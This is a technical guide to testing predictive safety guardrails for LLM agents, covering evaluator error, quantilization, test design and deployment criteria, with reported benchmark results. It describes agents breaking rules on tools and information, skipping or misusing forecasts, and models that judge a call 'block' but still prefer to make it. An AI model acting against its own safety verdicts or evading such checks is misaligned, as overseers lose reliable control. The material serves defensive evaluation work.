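A builder who needs to choose among plans can reduce the effect of errors by using several predictors and counting only each plan's lowest score. In the example with heavy-tailed errors, the largest error among 10,000 plans was typically about 120. With three predictors whose errors are independent, a plan's lowest score is far too high only if all three greatly overrate it, and the largest error typically falls to about 5.

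Predictors trained on similar data will make many of the same mistakes, though. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) reviews earlier work in which combining several learned judges reduced hacking but didn't eliminate it, because the judges shared systematic errors. If all three predictors overrate one plan in 1,000, a search through 10,000 plans will include about ten such plans. Counting the lowest score also means that a new and better plan will be rejected if even one predictor undervalues it.

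Comparing fewer plans also helps when large errors are common. Cutting the search from 10,000 plans to 100 raises the chosen plan's true value from 0.03 to 0.3 in the heavy-tailed example, but lowers it from 2.7 to 1.8 when errors are normally distributed. Considering only two or three plans can still be unsafe if something has already selected them for the wrong reasons, as one of Turner's critics observed.

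The agent could also choose at random from the better plans instead of taking the best. Taylor proposed this method in 2015 under the name quantilization, and Farquhar and colleagues mention it. The agent could draw plans one at a time from a policy's ordinary output and carry out the first that scores in the top tenth, which would take about ten draws on average. The table gives the average true value of the chosen plan in the two examples.

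| Choice | Normal errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 10,000 | 2.7 | 0.03 |
| Best of 100 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| First plan in the top tenth | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Any plan at random | 0 | 0 |

The method gives up some value when errors are normal to protect against cases where they aren't. Choosing from the top tenth makes any plan at most ten times as likely as it is in the policy's ordinary output. If one ordinary plan in 10,000 is disastrous, the chance of choosing one is at most one in 1,000, however badly the evaluator overrates it. A search through 10,000 plans would have a 63% chance of including at least one disastrous plan, and would choose it if the evaluator overrated it enough.

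A 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster per choice adds up to about 10% over 100 choices, so an agent that takes many irreversible actions needs a stricter check as well. The limit also depends on the policy's ordinary plans being reasonably safe. If the policy was trained on the same evaluator's scores, plans that exploit the evaluator's errors may already be common, and choosing at random from the top tenth could make them ten times as common. A builder who wants this protection should therefore draw plans from a policy that has never been trained on the evaluator's scores.

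## Testing the predictor, the judge and the whole system

To shrink scores, limit a search or set a refusal threshold, a builder needs to know roughly how wrong the evaluator is, and can find out only by testing it. Testing only the finished system mixes the predictor's mistakes with the judge's and with the agent's reaction to refusals. A builder learns more by testing the predictor on recorded runs, then the judge on outcomes known to be true, and finally comparing the combined system with a direct evaluator that uses the same amount of compute.

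*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* covers much of this topic using two test environments. In HarnessAudit, an agent does digital work, such as filing a compliance report, under rules about which tools, files and information it may use. In IS-Bench, an agent does simulated household tasks, such as cleaning an electric fan, where doing steps in the wrong order can be dangerous.

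### Scoring the predictor on recorded runs

The tester takes the log of a finished run and cuts it off at one action. The predictor receives the log up to that point, the proposed action and the safety rules, and forecasts what follows. The tester then checks the forecast against the rest of the log. In the study, seven language models forecast whether a given future action would be risky and which rules it would break. The forecasts reached up to six actions ahead in HarnessAudit and three in IS-Bench, counting the proposed action as the first.

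Each label applies to one action. Suppose an agent reads an internal report, drafts a public summary, publishes it with people's personal details, and then confirms that it has finished. Only publishing is labelled risky. A predictor asked at the start about the confirmation should answer "safe", even though the harm will already have happened by then.

Accuracy, the share of forecasts that are right, hides missed risks because most actions are safe. These invented figures are for three predictors tested on the same 1,000 actions, 50 of them risky.

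| Predictor | Risks caught | False alarms | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never warns | 0 of 50 | 0 of 950 | 95% | none | 0% |
| Warns rarely | 20 of 50 | 10 of 950 | 96% | 67% | 40% |
| Warns readily | 45 of 50 | 95 of 950 | 90% | 32% | 90% |

Precision is the share of warnings that are right, and recall is the share of risky actions that get a warning. The most accurate of the three predictors misses 30 of the 50 risky actions. If a missed risk counts 20 times as much as a false alarm, that predictor's errors total 610 units, compared with 195 for the least accurate predictor, which warns readily.

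The study also measured whether the predictor identified the right rule. Among all actions that either the log or the predictor marked as risky, the study counted how often the two listed at least one rule in common. If the predictor flags the summary for its file format rather than its personal details, the warning counts toward recall but not toward this measure, and it wouldn't help the agent remove those details. False alarms also lower the result. In the table, the predictor that warns readily could score at most 45 out of 145, or 31%, so a builder still needs recall as a separate figure.

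Several models had fairly high accuracy but low recall. Recall and rule-matching often dropped sharply after the first action, while accuracy stayed about the same. However, Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to simulate agents' environments, kept fairly steady recall when it judged the future action directly, and some IS-Bench results recovered for actions further ahead. Forecasting one step at a time did not fix the low recall. For Qwen3.5-27B, six actions ahead and with the full rules, step-by-step forecasts were more accurate overall than direct ones but caught fewer risks. This gives some support to SafePred's single long-term forecast, although the better method varied by model and measure.

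The test is also harsher on longer-range predictions, because a log contains only the path the agent took. A predictor that correctly gives a 40% chance of a leak will look wrong whenever the agent happens to avoid one. If the environment allows restarts, the tester can run the agent 50 times from the same point and check whether about 20 of the runs end in a leak.

The rules in the predictor's input also affected the results. In IS-Bench, some predictors received the task's own rules, others received rules extracted from a separate set of tasks, and others received only general safety advice. High accuracy with weak recall was most noticeable when predictors didn't have the task's own rules. A builder should therefore run this test with the rules the guardrail will have when deployed, not with rules written for the benchmark.

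### Scoring the judge on true outcomes

To test the judge, evaluators give it a true account of what happened instead of a forecast. People who have investigated the outcome write the account and decide how bad the outcome was, so any disagreement with the judge is about the scoring. They need to know the outcome because raters who don't can reward bad advice, as in the RLHS shopping experiments. The account must also describe what really happened, even if the logs show something else. Evaluators can create such cases by staging tampering, as in the elicitation experiments.

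The tester then gives the same judge the predictor's forecasts of the same actions. Suppose the judge rejects 90 of 100 harmful actions when it reads true accounts and 60 when it reads forecasts. The judge's errors account for 10 of the 40 misses, and errors in the forecasts account for the other 30. Improving the predictor would then help much more than replacing the judge.

One case in the study shows why the judge needs its own test. An agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The guardrail blocked the first attempt and advised the agent to switch off the strip, but the strip couldn't be switched off in the simulator. When the agent proposed to pour anyway, the same guardrail gave the action a risk of 0.45, below its threshold of 0.7, on the grounds that pouring was the core of the task and the agent could manage the hazard by pouring carefully. The agent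 poured the water, and the safety check failed. The model had mentioned the live strip in its assessment, so it had predicted the danger but scored the risk too low.

In another case the cause is less clear. An agent asked for a forecast before filing a compliance report, and the model found no violation because the report contained no private data and stayed within the agent's permissions. The agent filed it, and the benchmark's evaluator recorded a breach of a rule about access to neighbouring cases. The final verdict doesn't show whether the model missed the access or didn't realise that the rule covered it. Giving the judge the sentence "the agent used records from a neighbouring case" would show which.

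### No forecasts, optional forecasts and enforced forecasts

After scoring each part separately, the tester can measure how the combined system affects an agent. The study compared three conditions. In one, the agent worked without any forecasts. In another, it could ask for a forecast of a proposed action and then do as it liked. In the strictest, a guardrail sent each eligible action to the predictor and either let it through or returned it with an explanation. The agent had to revise any returned action, and the guardrail checked the new version from scratch. The environments' own permissions and restrictions applied throughout.

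Four models acted as agents, and by default each also made its own forecasts. The table shows the HarnessAudit scores for safety adherence and task completion, both out of 100. Safety adherence falls when an agent oversteps the limits on tools, resources or information, and task completion gives partial credit.

| Agent | Safety: none | Safety: optional | Safety: enforced | Completion: none | Completion: optional | Completion: enforced |
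|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 85.2 |

Enforced forecasts raised safety adherence for all four agents, although GLM and GPT-5.6-Terra completed noticeably less of their work. Optional forecasts made two agents less safe. With Qwen3.5-27B still the agent but Gemini or DeepSeek as the predictor, optional forecasts again lowered its safety score, by about five or six points, and enforced forecasts raised it by three or four. The drop with optional forecasts is therefore probably real for this agent.

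The household results were much less favourable. The share of runs confirmed as both successful and safe rose only for Gemini under enforcement, from 20.4% to 33.0%. It barely changed for Qwen and GPT-5.6-Terra, and fell from 28.3% to 21.2% for GLM.

Even Gemini's gain is uncertain. The published percentages are consistent with 157 scored runs without forecasts but only 94 with enforced ones, so the two conditions may cover different mixes of tasks. The study also reports a version of the measure that excludes runs whose safety the evaluator could not determine. On that version, Gemini's figure rises from 23.0% without forecasts to 43.7% with enforced ones. Part of this increase comes from excluding more runs, since the evaluator reached a verdict on about 89% of runs without forecasts and 76% with enforced ones. A builder can avoid both problems by running every condition on the same tasks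 and counting unresolved runs as failures.

These figures can change even when the model uses no forecasts. In IS-Bench, GPT-5.6-Terra never used the forecasting tool, yet its rate of safe success was 27.5% without the tool and 22.0% when it was available. The difference must come from either chance or the description of the tool in the model's instructions. In HarnessAudit, Qwen's three baselines, all without forecasts, also ranged from 76.8 to 78.8. A tester should repeat the baseline several times before drawing conclusions from a gap of a few points.

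Enforcing forecasts greatly increased token use. In HarnessAudit, the average task took about 135,000 tokens without forecasts, 288,000 with optional ones and 850,000 with enforced ones, or 6.3 times the baseline. In IS-Bench, enforced forecasts took about 141,000 tokens, or 3.2 times the baseline.

### A direct evaluator with the same budget

The study doesn't compare the enforced forecasts with a direct evaluator that uses as many tokens, so it can't show whether predicting consequences was a good use of them. A fair baseline would use the same model, rules and history. It would also be able to refuse actions, explain why and ask for another attempt, since much of SafePred's advantage seemed to come from its feedback. If the factored evaluator uses 6,000 tokens on an action, the direct one could write three separate 2,000-token verdicts and take the majority.

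Published comparisons rarely do this. In Chen and colleagues' tests, SafePred used about 56% more tokens per task than the reactive guardrail HarmonyGuard. For individual steps, they reported accuracy and false alarms but not recall, so we can't tell how many dangerous steps either guardrail missed.

The two evaluators should also have the same false-alarm rate, because refusing more often is an easy way to catch more harm. Lin and colleagues set DreamGuard's thresholds with a method that would work for any evaluator that returns a risk score. The tester runs the evaluator on n safe runs, notes the highest score in each, and sorts these from lowest to highest. For a target false-alarm rate of α, the threshold is the score in position

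k = ⌈(n + 1) × (1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 safe runs and a target of 5%, it is the 95th score. A new safe run then has about a 5% chance of exceeding it, provided it resembles the runs used to set it. The tester can do this separately for each evaluator, then count how many unsafe runs each one stops.

In Lin and colleagues' own comparison, how well DreamGuard does against direct evaluators depends heavily on false alarms. On AgentDojo, the direct evaluator AgentDoG-1.5 caught 76.6% of unsafe runs and raised false alarms on 19.6% of safe ones, while DreamGuard caught 76.9% with false alarms on 29.4%. On ASSE-Security, the direct evaluator PolicyGuard caught more unsafe runs than DreamGuard (85.1% against 77.2%) but raised more than three times as many false alarms. Forecasting in DreamGuard's numerical form therefore helped on some benchmarks and not on others.

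SafePred did worse on two of the four benchmarks than its low detection rates alone suggest, because it flagged safe runs more often than unsafe ones. This makes its flags useless as warnings on those benchmarks. On SafetyDrift it flagged 37.0% of unsafe runs and 44.4% of safe ones. These percentages fit 27 runs of each kind, which would make the gap only two runs. The gap was larger on ASSE-Security, where SafePred flagged 14.7% of unsafe runs and 30.8% of safe ones.

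A guardrail also has to intervene before harm occurs. Lin and colleagues counted how often each guardrail intervened before the first hazardous action. GuardAgent, which mostly assesses the current action, did so in 87.1% of unsafe SafetyDrift runs, about three actions early on average. But it also flagged two thirds of the safe runs, and a guardrail that flags nearly everything will usually flag unsafe runs early. DreamGuard intervened early in 96.3% of unsafe runs with few false alarms, but its training data also came from SafetyDrift.

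### Replacing the forecasts with nonsense

A guardrail can raise a safety score without predicting consequences, because an agent that keeps getting refusals does less. The guardrail study checked for this by altering the forecasts in the enforced condition. Some versions deleted the explanation, garbled its key words, or replaced it with filler or an unrelated sentence such as "This workspace contains several folders and documents." Another version inverted the forecast, so that the guardrail treated risky actions as safe and safe ones as risky. The table covers Qwen3.5-27B in HarnessAudit and includes a test that replaced the forecasts with real results.

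| Feedback | Decision to block | Safety | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No forecasts | None | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal forecasts | From the forecast | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Unrelated text | From the original forecast | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Inverted forecasts | Reversed | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Action tried in a sandbox | From the real result | 84.7 | 78.3 |

Unrelated text gave a higher safety score than real explanations did. The guardrail still used the original risk judgement, so it kept blocking actions the predictor rated as dangerous, and the agent lost only the advice. The result shows that Qwen's safety gain didn't depend on reading a sensible explanation, but it doesn't show that the forecasts were worthless. The agent probably completed less because it had to guess what was wrong without the advice.

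Like Qwen, GLM behaved more safely and completed less work when the explanation was missing, unrelated or garbled. Gemini also completed less work in all three cases but became less safe, so it apparently did use the explanations.

Inverted forecasts gave the highest safety scores. Gemini scored 100 out of 100 for safety but 4.7 for task completion, and GLM scored 87.4 for safety and 19.8 for completion. Most actions are safe, so a guardrail using inverted forecasts blocks most of them. Some dangerous actions may get through, but an agent that does little has few chances to break a rule.

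A published safety gain is therefore weak evidence of foresight unless the researchers ran controls like these. Chen and colleagues removed parts of SafePred one at a time, but they didn't feed the agent false forecasts. Another easy control is to refuse actions at random, as often as the guardrail does. If a guardrail that refuses 20% of actions raises safety by eight points, and random refusals at the same rate raise it by seven, the forecasts account for about one point.

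Reporting the share of tasks the agent completed without breaking a rule also helps, because an agent can't raise that share by doing nothing. SafePred does better on this measure than on safety alone. It reached 34% on OS-Harm, compared with 22% for the unguarded agent and 23% for HarmonyGuard.

### Why sandbox checks still left violations

In the sandbox test, the guardrail tried each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment and checked what happened against the safety rules. This is close to having a perfect predictor for the next action, so it gives a rough idea of how much a better short-term predictor could help. Sandboxing did not improve safety for Qwen or GLM. For Gemini, it raised safety from 72.2 to 82.4 and slightly improved completion. A builder can run this test before developing a better predictor.

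All three agents still broke rules, because a run can be unsafe even if each action passes its own check. In an example from Lin and colleagues, an agent finds an internal file, moves it into a workspace folder and later creates a public link to share it. Each action looks routine. A sandbox test of the last one would show a working link to a workspace file, and a check with no record of where the file came from would pass it. The sandbox also applies only the checks somebody has written, and an agent can choose badly later despite good evidence about an earlier step.

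A sandbox that keeps its state through the whole run would catch the shared file. No copy of the computer system will show harms that depend on people, such as the result of an audit next year.

### Agents that don't ask and agents that don't obey

In the optional condition, the agent has to ask for forecasts, and agents often don't. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, gave nine models that handle images and text a simulator they could consult before acting. In the four agent tasks (two grid puzzles, home navigation and robot manipulation), the simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so its forecasts were never wrong.

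Models consulted the simulator in anywhere from 7% to over 99% of agent tasks. On visual questions, where a video model produced the forecasts, most models consulted it in fewer than 2% of cases and GPT-5 never did. Access to a perfect simulator didn't reliably help. Llama-4-Maverick consulted it almost every time, and its average success rate on the agent tasks fell from 35% to 27%. GPT-5's rose from 47% to 48%. Requiring agents to simulate each action before taking it lowered success further on all four tasks.

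Qian and colleagues attribute much of this to agents that kept replanning or repeating actions after a simulation, though the breakdown is rough because GPT-4o helped classify the causes. They found that runs with more simulations succeeded less often, but agents may have simulated more on harder tasks. Agents also tended to simulate only the option they already favoured. An agent that simulates several options and compares them has a better chance of discovering that its first idea was wrong.

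These models are from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones in the guardrail study behaved similarly. When forecasts were optional, the agents consulted the predictor in 25–47% of HarnessAudit runs and at most 16% of household runs. In HarnessAudit they changed their action after about nine in ten consultations, but the recorded rate at which unsafe actions became safe was at most 20%. Frequent revisions are therefore not evidence that the forecasts are improving safety. In some reported cases, agents that had already prepared an action took a forecast of zero risk as reassurance and carried out the action without further checks.

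A model may also act against its own verdict. In *Says Block, Still Acts*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave three open-weight models two versions of the same workplace scenarios. One version asked whether a proposed tool call should be allowed or blocked, and the other asked the model to choose its next action from several tool calls. In the most important scenarios, the proposed call would have worked but the rules forbade it.

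The researchers measured the model's preference from the probabilities it gave to each call:

margin = ℓ(forbidden call) − log Σ e^ℓ(alternative)

Here ℓ is the average log-probability per token of a call, and the sum is over the permitted alternatives. If ℓ is −0.2 for the forbidden call and −1.0 and −1.5 for two alternatives, the margin is about 0.33. A higher margin means a stronger preference for the forbidden call.

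In 16 of 60 held-out scenarios, Qwen3-32B correctly answered "block" but still preferred the forbidden call. Mistral Small 3.2 did so in 35, and Gemma 3 27B in all 60. While the models were choosing, probes could still read from their activations whether the call was permitted. But altering the activations in a way that strongly pushed the verdict towards "block" had only 1–4% as much effect on the choice of action as a change designed to influence that choice directly.

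These were preferences in invented scenarios, and the researchers didn't let the models carry out the calls. But a builder still shouldn't assume that a model that passes the judge's test will act on its judgements as an agent. Writing "block" into the prompt from outside did shift the models' preferences strongly, which is a reason to give the agent a verdict from a separate evaluator. Ordinary code that blocks the action is safer still, because it doesn't depend on the agent's preferences.

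### Results that should stop deployment

The builder should write down the pass marks before running any tests, because it is easy to excuse a result afterwards. Each of the following is a reason not to deploy a factored evaluator as the safeguard on irreversible actions.

- The predictor misses more serious harms than the agreed limit, at any distance ahead that the guardrail relies on. High accuracy doesn't make up for this. Even a clean result on 30 serious cases is compatible with missing nearly one in ten.
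- The guardrail flags safe runs about as often as unsafe ones.
- The judge approves a true description of a serious harm, or reverses its verdict when someone rewords the same facts.
- Staged tampering gets a good score.
- A direct evaluator with the same model, tokens and false-alarm rate stops as many harmful actions. The builder should then use the direct one, unless people need forecasts they can read and dispute.
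- Random refusals at the same rate produce most of the safety gain.
- Safety rises but the share of tasks completed safely doesn't.
- The gain is no larger than the difference between two runs of the unguarded agent.
- Serious violations continue when sandbox results replace the forecasts. A better short-term predictor won't fix this, so the builder needs checks that cover the whole run.
- The agent can act without consulting the predictor, or nothing but its own judgement makes it obey a refusal.
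- An action runs after the predictor crashes, times out or uses up its allowed attempts. The tester should cause each of these failures on purpose, since a guardrail can pass every other test and still let a deletion through the first time its predictor goes offline.
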